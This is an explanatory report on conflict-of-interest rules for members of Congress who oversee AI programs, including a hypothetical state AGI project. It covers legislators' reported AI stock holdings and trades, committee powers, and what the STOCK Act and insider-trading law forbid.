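# Conflict-of-interest rules for legislators who oversee AI programs

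## What is a conflict of interest for a legislator who oversees an AI program?

An official has a conflict of interest when a private financial interest could affect, or appear to affect, how they do their job. For members of the US Congress, that interest is often stock. Members may own shares in companies whose fortunes depend on what Congress funds or forbids. AI has added many such companies, including developers that sell models to the military, cloud firms that run the models, and chipmakers that supply both. An overseer is a legislator on a committee that authorizes, funds or supervises a government program, and a program contractor is a company that supplies the program with models, chips, computing power or services. An overseer who owns part of a contractor for the program they oversee has a conflict of interest.

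A legislator can have a conflict of interest regardless of her motive or the outcome. If she owns $100,000 of shares in a chipmaker, she has a conflict as soon as her committee takes up a bill to buy chips, even if she votes as she would have without the shares. Holding the shares in her husband's name makes little difference, because US disclosure rules treat the investments of a legislator, spouse and dependent children as household holdings.

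The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) quotes a 1989 bipartisan task force that described a range of conflicts. At one end are interests that members share with their voters, as when a farmer represents a farming district. The task force thought these unavoidable in a representative government. At the other end is the official who uses the office to enrich himself, which the task force called corruption. Most of the difficult cases fall between these ends. For example, a representative whose district is full of AI workers may own the same shares as thousands of her constituents. A colleague on the committee that buys the product may also own those shares but represent a district with no AI companies, so he can't say that he shares the interest with his constituents.

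Bribery and insider trading are narrower than conflict of interest, and both are crimes. An official commits bribery by corruptly taking or seeking something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The federal statute, which the data service TRAC reprints in *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, explicitly covers members of Congress. A senator would violate it if she wrote a cloud company's product into the defense bill in return for the company paying off her debts. Insider trading means trading on material nonpublic information, which is information that the public does not have and that a reasonable investor would consider important. A representative would commit it if he learned in a closed briefing that the Pentagon was about to switch to a new AI supplier and bought that supplier's shares the same afternoon. The STOCK Act of 2012 affirms that the insider-trading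 laws apply to members of Congress.

Suppose a senator has owned shares in the cloud company for ten years. She accepts no payment, makes no trade, and votes to fund its contract. She has a conflict of interest, but on those facts she has committed neither crime.

### Information, influence and favors

Private interests can influence a legislator's oversight work, or benefit from it, in three ways. Distinguishing them is useful because a rule that blocks one may do nothing about another.

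In the information channel, an overseer trades on what they learn through the job before the public finds out, and gains at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade. This may not harm the program itself, since the contract goes where it would have gone anyway.

A legislator uses the influence channel when she makes decisions that raise the value of what she owns. She can do this without confidential information or trading, as long as she has a holding and a vote that affects it. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 bill would prohibit defense contractors from buying back their own shares or paying dividends, unless a company wins a waiver by submitting a plan for investment in research, factories and its workforce. A committee member with contractor stock would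 have been voting on her own dividends. The same bill directs the Pentagon to prepare to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "at scale and speed", which favors companies that sell them. A single bill can therefore lower the value of a member's holdings in one section and raise it in another, and the net effect may be hard to work out, even for the member.

The favors channel consists of campaign money and later jobs. A legislator who owns only index funds can still hope that a contractor's executives will give to her next campaign, or that the company will hire her when she leaves office. That hope can matter even if nobody strikes a bargain, in which case there is no bribe. Selling shares does not close this channel. A ban on trading would address the information channel, but it would leave members with their existing holdings and the influence those holdings have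 on them.

### The committees and what they can do

Congress writes the laws that create federal programs, funds the programs, and oversees them, but does not run them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes oversight as making sure that laws work as intended and that agencies administer them effectively and economically.

Committees do most of the oversight, and responsibility for AI is spread among them. The table draws mainly on the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025, May 2026 version), a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The guide omits the appropriations committees, which control funding.

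| Area | Committees | What they oversee that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Senate and House Armed Services | The Defense Department, military research and procurement; in the House, also large parts of the Energy Department |
| Intelligence | Senate and House Intelligence | The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies |
| Money | Senate and House Appropriations | Annual funding for federal agencies, with a defense subcommittee in each chamber |
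| Energy | Senate Energy and Natural Resources; House Energy and Commerce | The Energy Department; in the Senate, specifically its national laboratories |
| Commerce and science | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation; House Science, Space, and Technology | Civilian research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency |

Other committees matter to particular companies. For example, the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees oversee export controls, which determine where a chipmaker may sell its best products.

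An authorizing committee, such as Armed Services, writes the policy and recommends how much an agency may spend, and the appropriations committees then write the bills that provide the money. Either step can determine whether a product succeeds or fails. Breaking Defense reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee, in its 2027 bill, cut $1 billion of advance procurement money for a new class of battleship and left about $850 million for developing it.

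Agencies award contracts, but committees can set terms that favor one supplier over another without naming either. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate committee's draft would require AI-enabled weapons to allow human supervision and manual control, and to keep records of how they select targets. A company that already builds its systems that way would have an advantage over one that does not.

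Congress can also require an agency to notify it before a program starts or to report regularly on cost and progress. The Senate draft would add a central record of AI failures and near misses. If an agency or company refuses a committee's request for information, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI grant that power, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2015) found that most committees had adopted their own procedures for using it. These procedures can give one member considerable power. The chair of the Senate Homeland Security committee can subpoena witnesses without the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Future of Life Institute noted in May 2026 that Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce committee chair, was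 seeking the same power.

Much oversight is less formal than this. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, a short guide, counts informal contact between members or their staff and executive officials as oversight. A member or aide can phone a program manager to convey a committee's wishes or get news of a contract, and the call can leave far less of a record than a hearing.

### What a state AGI project would be

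Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. A state AGI project would be a government-run or government-directed program to build it, probably classified and dependent on private suppliers. There is no public evidence that one exists, so the discussion of its oversight below is inferred from how Congress handles other secret programs.

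The idea has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as signs of how far the nuclear analogy has spread and thinks it is misdirecting policy. In October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force coordinates federal AI efforts, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and its announced duties do not include building AGI.

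*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several forms a real project could take, including nationalizing the AI developers, starting a separate government project, and forming a public-private partnership. A partnership already has some support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a route that would need no formal takeover. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, the president might compel companies to accept government contracts and might steer scarce supplies toward the project. If the project took most of the available computing power, rivals could no longer train leading models. She notes that lawyers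 would contest this use of the act. But anyone who knew of such a plan in advance would have very valuable information about the chipmakers, the chosen developers, and the developers left out.

All of these routes depend on private companies, which have the researchers, the models and the chip designs. The Pentagon's position in early 2026 illustrates this dependence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the department responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Such disputes affect a company's value, and Congress can take a side in them.

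Only a few legislators would probably oversee a classified project, because existing law already limits who in Congress learns about secret programs. The Pentagon runs its most secret work as special access programs. Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the department from starting one until it has notified the armed services committees, the appropriations committees and the appropriations defense subcommittees in each chamber, and waited 30 days. The section also provides for reports to those committees, though Congress scheduled the annual ones to end in 2021. If the defense secretary decides that a detail is too sensitive for a report, it goes only to the chair and ranking member of each committee and subcommittee, at most twelve of Congress's 535 voting members. A similar rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers the Energy Department's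 nuclear weapons agency and lets its administrator waive the waiting period and inform only the committee leaders.

If the intelligence agencies ran the project, even fewer legislators might be told about it. The president must generally keep both intelligence committees informed of covert actions, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to the "Gang of Eight": the chairs and ranking members of the two committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate. Other sensitive intelligence matters may be handled through oral "Gang of Four" briefings, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) compares with the statutory procedure. Building an AI system is not obviously a covert action, so the Gang of Eight rule, as written, might not apply. Even so, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or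 Collaboration?*, the White House commonly told only a few leaders about activities like the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, although some members argued that the program was not a covert action and that Congress was owed full briefings.

A cleared committee is a small committee whose members receive classified information about a program that other legislators don't receive. Congress could create a new one: the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee on AI, drawn from both chambers, in response to the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse would have an expert board make technical safety decisions, but the board would still need an act of Congress to give it authority, and the Senate would confirm its members under the models she suggests.

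### Where the criminal law stops

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive-branch officials from acting on particular matters that affect their own finances or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* explains, the interests of people close to them. The statute does not cover members of Congress, because section 202 of the same title, which appears in the FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statutes*, excludes them from the "officers" and "employees" to whom section 208 applies. If a Pentagon official and a senator each own $50,000 of stock in the same AI contractor, the official must ordinarily stay out of the decision to award the company a contract, but the senator may draft the provision that funds the contract, argue for it in committee, and vote for it.

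Straus (2025), in *Taking Stock of the STOCK Act*, told a House committee that neither federal law nor the rules of either chamber prohibit members from owning or trading particular assets, or require them to sell anything on taking office. Members may not use their positions improperly for personal gain, and each chamber has its own rules and customs on when to abstain from a vote. Beyond that, Congress has relied on public disclosure. House members have had to disclose their finances under a House rule since 1968 and under a statute since 1978.

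In 1977 a House commission considered requiring members to sell holdings and disqualifying them from votes when they had a conflict, but it preferred disclosure and "the discipline of the electoral process". The House Ethics Committee gives two main reasons for this approach. A member who cannot vote leaves a whole district without a voice, and a member of Congress, unlike most executive officials, must make decisions about every part of the economy. Senators may keep their holdings, but some Senate committee staff must generally sell substantial holdings that their committee's work may directly affect, unless the ethics committee approves another arrangement.

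## How much could legislators gain from the AI programs they oversee?

Members of Congress may keep their shares while they legislate on AI, so how much they could gain depends first on what they own. They must report their household holdings, and the investigative news site Sludge has added up the AI investments in those reports. Moore (2026), in *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry*, counted at least 105 members, about one in five, whose households had AI investments. Together, these investments were worth between $75 million and $287 million.

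Moore and Shaw (2026) updated the figures for The Nation in October, in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*, to at least 106 members with holdings worth between $82.8 million and $325 million. They valued the holdings as of September 17, the day before Sludge published its original count, so the increase probably comes from added or corrected data rather than a month of buying.

Two families hold roughly half of the AI investments that members reported. The family of Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker, reported AI holdings worth between $28.4 million and $134.9 million, and the family of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, reported between $8.5 million and $38 million. The other 104 members average between $440,000 and $1.5 million each. Most of them probably have less than the average, because a few large portfolios raise it.

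Moore and Shaw give examples from both parties:

| Member | Household's reported AI interests | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Gottheimer, Democrat | $8.5 million to $38 million, including Microsoft, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the data-center supplier Vertiv | Co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI |
| Kevin Hern, Republican | Up to $3.8 million in Amazon, Alphabet, makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and an AI fund | Chaired the House Republican Policy Committee; senator since November 30, 2026 |
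| Gil Cisneros, Democrat | Up to $1.2 million of purchases in 2026, including Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and TSMC | House Armed Services Committee |
| Lisa McClain, Republican | Up to $515,000 of purchases since December 2025 in four AI companies, three of them private | Chair of the House Republican Conference |
| April McClain Delaney, Democrat | Up to $500,000 in Zephyr AI, a drug developer, through a family trust | House Science, Space, and Technology Committee |

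Of these five, Cisneros has the most direct overlap with military AI. He sits on the committee that writes the defense bill, and he traded shares in Palantir, Oracle and Snowflake, which sell AI products or services to the military.

At least 44 of the 106 members serve on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, semiconductors or trade with China, which is a broad definition of oversight. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Judiciary Committee each have about ten members with AI investments, worth up to $9 million and $5 million respectively. Both are very important for regulating AI companies, but neither would be the main overseer of a classified military project.

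The totals are imprecise because members report values in broad ranges, and the top of Moore and Shaw's estimate is almost four times the bottom. They also depend on what counts as an AI company. Nvidia earned more than 92 percent of its latest quarterly revenue from data centers, according to Moore, so its shares are almost entirely an investment in AI. Amazon's AI cloud business had passed $25 billion in revenue, but Amazon also has an enormous retail business. A $100,000 holding adds $100,000 to the total whether it is in Nvidia, Amazon, or Tempus AI, a drug-discovery company that would probably gain little from a defense program.

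### Trades in companies that a member's committee oversees

Kadoa's *1 in 10 Members of Congress Traded Stocks Their Committees Oversee* lists 55 members whose households traded in companies their own committees deal with. The list covers trades between January 3, 2025 and October 12, 2026, and includes 41 members of the House and 14 of the Senate. Kadoa, a data company, matched trades in House and Senate filings to each member's committees and subcommittees, with help from USAspending, the public database of federal spending.

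Many of the matches have little to do with AI. McClain leads the list with 61 companies, but they are largely banks, brokers and insurers, because she sits on the Financial Services Committee. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, is a more relevant case because his household traded Alphabet and Microsoft five times each while he sat on the House subcommittee for communications and technology. His filings don't show whose account was used.

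Kadoa found few members with such trades on the committees most likely to oversee a military AI project: three on each Armed Services committee, two on Senate Appropriations and one on House Appropriations. Neither intelligence committee is on the list. Their members may have made no such trades, but the intelligence agencies keep many of their contracts secret, so an outsider would have trouble matching a trade to a supplier.

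Kadoa counts sales as well as purchases, so a member who sold her defense shares soon after joining Armed Services could appear on its list, while a colleague who had held the same shares for ten years without trading would not. Sludge's count includes the long-term holder but misses anyone who bought and sold between reports.

Estimates of possible gains also depend on which companies a committee is said to oversee. The household of Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who sits on Armed Services, traded 487 companies, and Kadoa linked only five of them to his committees. One was Palantir, which the household traded 18 times. Nvidia was not among the five, although *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promising to investigate the company when his party takes control in January 2027.

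The watchdog group CREW found that four senators or their relatives bought shares in Google, Nvidia, Meta or Amazon in May 2025, while the Senate was examining AI regulation, according to AlterNet's *These 4 senators brought 'AI-related stock'*. The senators were Republicans Shelley Moore Capito, Jerry Moran and John Boozman, and Democrat John Fetterman. The timing is weak evidence of anything improper, because these companies are among the most widely owned in the world and Congress now discusses AI so often that many ordinary purchases will coincide with a hearing.

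### Who controls the investments

When reporters ask members about their trades, a common answer is that somebody else made them.

A trust linked to Rep. Ro Khanna's wife, Ritu Ahuja, sold between $1,000 and $15,000 of Nvidia shares on September 3, 2026, and a similar amount on October 7. About a month after the second sale, a scandal broke over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the shares fell heavily. In November, Khanna denied knowing about either the scandal or the trust's sales beforehand, according to *Rep. Ro Khanna Faces Questions Over Stock Trading as Nvidia Investigation Looms* (Maxwell, 2026). He says that he does not trade stocks personally and has no control over the investments.

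The amounts make a plot look unlikely. Even if Nvidia had become worthless, the two sales would have saved the family no more than $30,000. They were also a tiny part of the household's trading, and with so many trades, some will look well timed by chance. Students at Georgetown University counted 4,787 disclosed trades by Khanna's household since January 2025, almost a third of all trades that House members reported. Skinner (2026), in *Khanna, Armstrong, McCaul*, reports 1,447 trades for the next most active House member, the Texas Republican Michael McCaul.

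Pelosi's office has said much the same as Khanna. Her husband, Paul, bought between $250,000 and $500,000 of Nvidia shares in January 2025. Her spokesman told NOTUS that she owns no stocks and has no knowledge of or involvement in the transactions. Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican who served in the Senate from March to November 2026, disclosed more than 700 trades, including hundreds of purchases soon after he arrived. A note on his filing attributed the March trades to an outside financial adviser.

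If these accounts are accurate, they largely ease the worry about inside information, because a member who doesn't choose the trades can't use a secret briefing to time them unless she passes the secret to whoever does. They do much less to ease the worry about influence. Khanna's family reports its individual trades, so he can find out which companies it has invested in, and he can still vote on matters that affect them. A qualified blind trust, by contrast, is run by an independent trustee who isn't allowed to tell the owner what it holds or trades.

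Owning the shares also doesn't determine how a member will behave. Khanna has called for a federal AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, and he has long supported limits on his colleagues' investments. Neither position looks like an attempt to raise the value of his family's portfolio.

### How Congress can change what a company is worth

The federal government already depends on a small group of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The department signed agreements for the program with 24 organizations, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. A state AGI project would probably use many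 of the same suppliers, and the legislators overseeing it would have several ways to raise or lower the value of those companies.

**Choosing the contractor.** Committees can favor one supplier through the contract terms they set. The gain to shareholders depends on the company's size. A $200 million contract would barely matter to Alphabet's investors, but it could transform a small supplier such as BigBear.ai, whose shares some members also own. A contract can also be worth more than the payment if other customers take it as a sign of quality.

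McClain's case involved the Pentagon's choice of a contractor. Her spouse bought up to $250,000 of xAI's private stock in December 2025, days before the Pentagon announced that it would integrate the company's models into its AI platform. Moore and Shaw offer no evidence that the household knew of the deal in advance. But the purchase gave the family of a senior House member a financial interest in the deal's success.

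**Buying chips.** A project to build AGI would need a very large number of chips, and Nvidia would be an obvious seller. But if Nvidia is already selling every chip it can get made, a government order might add little to its profits, because it would mainly change who receives the chips, not how many Nvidia sells. Shareholders would gain more if the government paid a higher price, guaranteed purchases for years ahead, or helped pay for new factories. Congress would have a say in all of these through the budget.

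**Controlling exports.** *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter of 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-center sales out of its next forecast, even though it still had American approval. A vote to permit exports may therefore be worth less to a shareholder than it appears, since sales also depend on the company and on China, while a vote to ban exports would rule out those sales. Hendrix and Jackson list export controls in the annual defense bill among the issues behind the Democrats' planned investigation.

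**Restricting rival labs.** If the government used the Defense Production Act to steer scarce chips to one developer, that company's shareholders would benefit from both its extra computing power and its competitors' shortage. Safety rules can have a similar but milder effect. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six large companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in December. If Congress made the commitments compulsory for everyone, the cost would burden small developers more than Google or Meta. A legislator with excellent safety reasons to vote for such a law could also profit from it by owning Google stock.

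If the government took over an AI company, the Constitution would require it to pay "just compensation", which courts usually take to mean fair market value. An AI company's market value depends heavily on the day. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each when it went public in November 2026, and they traded as high as $114.99 on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A buyout at the higher price would have paid the owners 39 percent more than one at $83. Congress might influence which date or formula the government used, and members who owned shares would know which choice would pay them the most.

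The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. It paid with grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act and a related military program. Existing shareholders gave up part of the company at a discount, but they gained a powerful co-owner that would benefit if Intel succeeded. If the government bought similar stakes in AI developers, a price set too high or too low would move billions of dollars between taxpayers and shareholders, who might include the legislators reviewing the deal.

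### What a $250,000 holding could gain

Most members of Congress earn $174,000 a year. Suppose a member of an Armed Services committee owns $250,000 of Nvidia stock.

On November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 14.01 percent, to $125.53, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining its accounting. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, calls it the steepest one-day fall since January 2025. The member's loss for the day would have been:

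$250,000 × 0.1401 = $35,025

The $35,025 loss is about a fifth of her salary. If she had learned of the inquiry in a closed briefing and sold the day before, she would have avoided the whole loss and probably committed a crime. A favorable decision that raised the price by the same amount would have earned her $35,025 without a trade.

November 20 is an extreme case. The shares had been falling for weeks, so the inquiry may not explain the whole drop. The SEC is also an executive agency that Congress does not direct from day to day. An export decision gives a more typical figure. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government would require a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and the shares fell about 7 percent the next day. A $250,000 holding would have lost roughly $17,000, or about a tenth of a legislator's annual salary.

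These sums overstate what the member could expect to gain by using her vote. Someone who trades on a secret gets the whole benefit if the secret is accurate and the market reacts as she expects. Someone who tries to influence a decision gets it only if her effort changes the result. If her support made a favorable decision 5 percentage points more likely, and the decision would raise the shares by 14 percent, her expected gain would be:

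0.05 × $35,025 ≈ $1,750

Few people would risk a political career for $1,750, but the expected gain grows with a legislator's power and wealth. A committee chair who could make the decision 50 percentage points more likely would have an expected gain of about $17,500 on the same holding. Some members own far more than $250,000. If the AI shares that Gottheimer's household reports rose by 1 percent, the family would gain between $85,000 and $380,000, or roughly half to twice his salary.

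### Public shares and private stakes

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. SpaceX, which had taken over the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, another AI developer, followed on November 19.

OpenAI appears to be the most important developer that is still private. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Legislators can still own a little of OpenAI indirectly through Microsoft, which has invested billions in it. Amazon shareholders have had a similar indirect interest in Anthropic. It is therefore hard to own shares in a large technology company, or in most index funds, without also owning part of an AI lab.

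US rules generally reserve shares in private companies for investors with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) or more than $1 million in assets apart from their home. An unmarried member whose only income is a congressional salary would not meet the income threshold. Those who do qualify can buy shares before the public can, and buying early has been very profitable in AI.

Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed to go public in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives its value in November. A $250,000 stake at the June valuation would have grown in proportion:

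$250,000 × (1,500 ÷ 965) ≈ $389,000

The gain is about $139,000, or 80 percent of a member's salary, in less than six months. By the afternoon of the first day, the shares were trading at around $95, well above the offer price, and at that price the gain would have exceeded a full year's salary. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because Anthropic issued new shares that diluted the old ones, and early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell.

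Anthropic gained that much value without winning any state AGI project. It is hard to guess how much such a project would be worth to the chosen lab. If it doubled the lab's value, a $250,000 stake would gain $250,000, or about 17 months' pay. But the government might cap the lab's profits, classify its best models so that it couldn't sell them, or buy it out cheaply, and its shareholders could then lose money. A legislator with a private stake would therefore care about the terms of the project at least as much as about which lab was chosen, and a committee has much more influence over the terms than over the choice of lab.

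Very small reported stakes can matter too, because their current value doesn't show voters how much they could grow. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disclosed that her spouse owns 10 percent of Nokturnal AI, a stake the filing valued at $1,000 or less. In February 2026 the Pentagon picked the company for its "Drone Dominance" program. If contracts made Nokturnal worth $5 million, which is small for an AI company, the stake would be worth $500,000.

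With private shares, the bigger worry is that a legislator will use her influence to help the company, rather than trade quickly on inside information. The shares have no daily market price, and she can't easily sell them right after a bad briefing. She has to wait for a listing, a takeover or a private buyer, and in the meantime her best way to protect the investment is to help the company succeed.

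### When the shares are in a competitor

Whether legislators with AI shares have a financial reason to go easy on AI companies depends on which shares they own. Suppose OpenAI won the project and an overseer's household owned shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had lost. The overseer would gain if the project ran into trouble and the government turned to Google instead. She would then have a financial interest in hostile hearings, strict safety tests and a smaller budget for the project.

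Tough safety questions from a legislator who owns a competitor's stock might still be useful, and a cleared committee could easily have too few skeptics. But her colleagues, and the public if it ever found out, would have no good way to tell a real safety concern from an attempt to get the contract moved. The contractor would also have an excuse to dismiss her criticism when it was right.

Many portfolios could both gain and lose from the same decision. Cisneros bought both Nvidia and AMD, which compete to sell AI chips, so a decision that favored one might cost him money on the other. Gottheimer's household owns stock in companies along the supply chain, from chip design to data-center equipment. Such an investor has little reason to care which lab wins, but gains when the government spends more on AI overall and loses when it slows AI down. This broad interest in the industry's growth could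 matter more than a stake in any one company if a committee ever has to decide whether to pause a dangerous project.

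## What does the STOCK Act forbid, and how is it enforced?

A legislator may keep her shares in AI companies while she oversees them, but she may not trade them using nonpublic information she learns through her work. The main law on such trades is the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act, which President Obama signed on April 4, 2012. Brian Baird, a Democratic congressman from Washington state, first proposed a version in 2006. It got little support until November 2011, when *60 Minutes* suggested that congressional leaders of both parties had profited from such information.

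The Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* (2013) explains that Congress was never exempt from the insider-trading laws, although news coverage left many people thinking it was. The Act stated explicitly that those laws apply to Congress, removed a doubt about whom a legislator would be cheating by trading on confidential information, and added a faster system for reporting trades.

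### What the Act requires

Under section 4, the central provision of the U.S. Congress' *Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012* (2012), each member and congressional employee owes a "duty arising from a relationship of trust and confidence" to Congress, the government and the American people. The duty applies to material nonpublic information that they get through their position or official work. The Congressional Research Service thinks it also bars a member from passing such information to someone else who then trades on it.

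Section 3 required the ethics committees to issue guidance that members may not use nonpublic information from their jobs to make a private profit. This rule is broader than insider-trading law because it isn't limited to securities. A member who learned where the government planned to build a secret data center and bought the land next door would break the rule, though the case would go to an ethics committee and might not go to a prosecutor.

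Section 6 requires members to report a trade of more than $1,000 in stocks, bonds or similar assets within 30 days of learning about it, and no later than 45 days after the trade. If a broker sells a member's chip stock on March 1 and tells her on March 5, her report is due on April 4. If he doesn't tell her until April 10, it is due on April 15. An amendment in August 2012 made clear that the reports must generally include trades by spouses and dependent children. Members don't have to file these reports for trades in a widely held investment fund if they have no control over what the fund owns.

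When a company first sells shares to the public, Section 12 lets members buy them only in ways that are open to the public generally. If an AI developer goes public, a senator may not accept shares that an investment bank has set aside for favored clients, but she may buy shares on the open market. The rule doesn't stop her from buying private shares before a company lists. Its text covers the official who files the disclosure reports but doesn't mention the official's spouse.

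The Act also requires members to disclose the mortgages on their own homes and to report within three business days any talks about future private jobs. A member convicted of felony insider trading committed while in office loses the pension earned in Congress.

In April 2013, about a year after passing the Act, Congress repealed its requirement to post financial reports online for most of the nearly 30,000 officials and employees it covered. Federal workers had objected that posting would expose them to identity theft and worse, and some had sued. A study by the National Academy of Public Administration had then found that online posting did little to help detect insider trading and could harm both employees and their agencies. Congress kept the requirement for members, candidates, the president, the vice president and the most senior appointees. Senior committee staff must still file reports,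 but anyone who wants to read them has to request a copy. This is a real gap for a committee with access to secret programs, since a staff director may know as much about them as the members do.

None of these provisions restricts what a member can own. The Act allowed Gil Cisneros's household to buy AI shares in 2026 while he sat on the House Armed Services Committee, as long as nobody traded on inside information and he reported the purchases on time. It would also have allowed him to vote on a bill that raised the value of the shares. Straus quotes the Senate's ethics manual, which describes public disclosure as the mechanism for "monitoring and deterring conflicts". The STOCK Act made that disclosure faster.

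### Prediction markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, such as a particular company winning a government deal. The Act doesn't mention these markets, but it probably forbids members from using nonpublic information to trade on the ones that US regulators oversee.

The reason is section 5, which extended a rule in commodities law to Congress. The rule bars officials from using nonpublic government information for personal gain in futures, options and swaps, contracts whose payments depend on a price or an event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator for these markets, claims authority over event contracts, although several states have fought it over sports bets. If a contract on which lab will win a state AGI project counts as a swap, a member who learned the answer in a briefing and bet on it would break the law.

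It is less clear whether she would have to report the bet. The quick reports cover stocks, bonds, commodity futures and other securities, and an event contract may not be any of these. A bet on an offshore site would be even harder for investigators to find.

### What prosecutors must prove

No federal statute defines insider trading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insider Trading*, judges worked out the elements of the offense from the general ban on securities fraud in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the SEC added its own rules.

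The Supreme Court narrowed the offense in 1980. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2011 that, under that decision, trading on inside information is fraud only if the trader already owes someone a duty of trust. Executives owe that duty to their company's shareholders, but a senator usually owes no such duty to Nvidia's shareholders, so this theory alone would not have barred her from trading on inside information about the company.

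In 1997 the Supreme Court accepted a second theory of insider trading, called misappropriation. The case involved a law firm partner who had bought shares and options in a company that his firm's client was about to bid for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case Slated for Trial*. He owed no duty to that company's shareholders, but he had cheated the people who trusted him with the secret. The STOCK Act applies this theory to legislators by specifying to whom they owe a duty of trust.

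Suppose a state AGI project buys its chips from one company. On Monday a member of the cleared committee learns in a classified briefing that the project will switch to a competitor. On Tuesday he sells $250,000 of the first company's shares. Two months later the news comes out and the shares fall 14 percent, so he has avoided a $35,000 loss.

Prosecutors must show that the information was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A 14 percent fall in the share price on the day of the news is strong evidence of materiality. But if the switch stayed secret, prosecutors might have no fall to cite. Losing one customer also may not matter much to a chipmaker that can sell everything it makes.

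They must also show that the information was nonpublic. Classification helps them because it means the government formally decided to keep the fact secret. The member's lawyers would look for any article that had predicted the switch.

The duty of trust is probably the easiest element to prove here, because he heard the news in a committee briefing. Proving it would be harder if a friend at the chip company had told him over dinner. The law firm Willkie notes that the Act applies only to information officials obtain in their official capacity, so prosecutors would need to show that the friend broke a duty of his own by talking.

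The next element is that the member traded on the basis of the information. Under an SEC rule, it is generally enough that he was aware of it when he sold. He would have a strong defense if he had arranged the sale in writing months earlier, or if an adviser who knew nothing of the briefing had made the decision.

Finally, to convict him of a crime, prosecutors must prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that he acted willfully. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. The SEC can also bring a civil case, where it has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Securities Law*, civil penalties can reach three times the gain or avoided loss, which would be $105,000 here. The SEC could also make him give up the $35,000.

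### The Speech or Debate Clause

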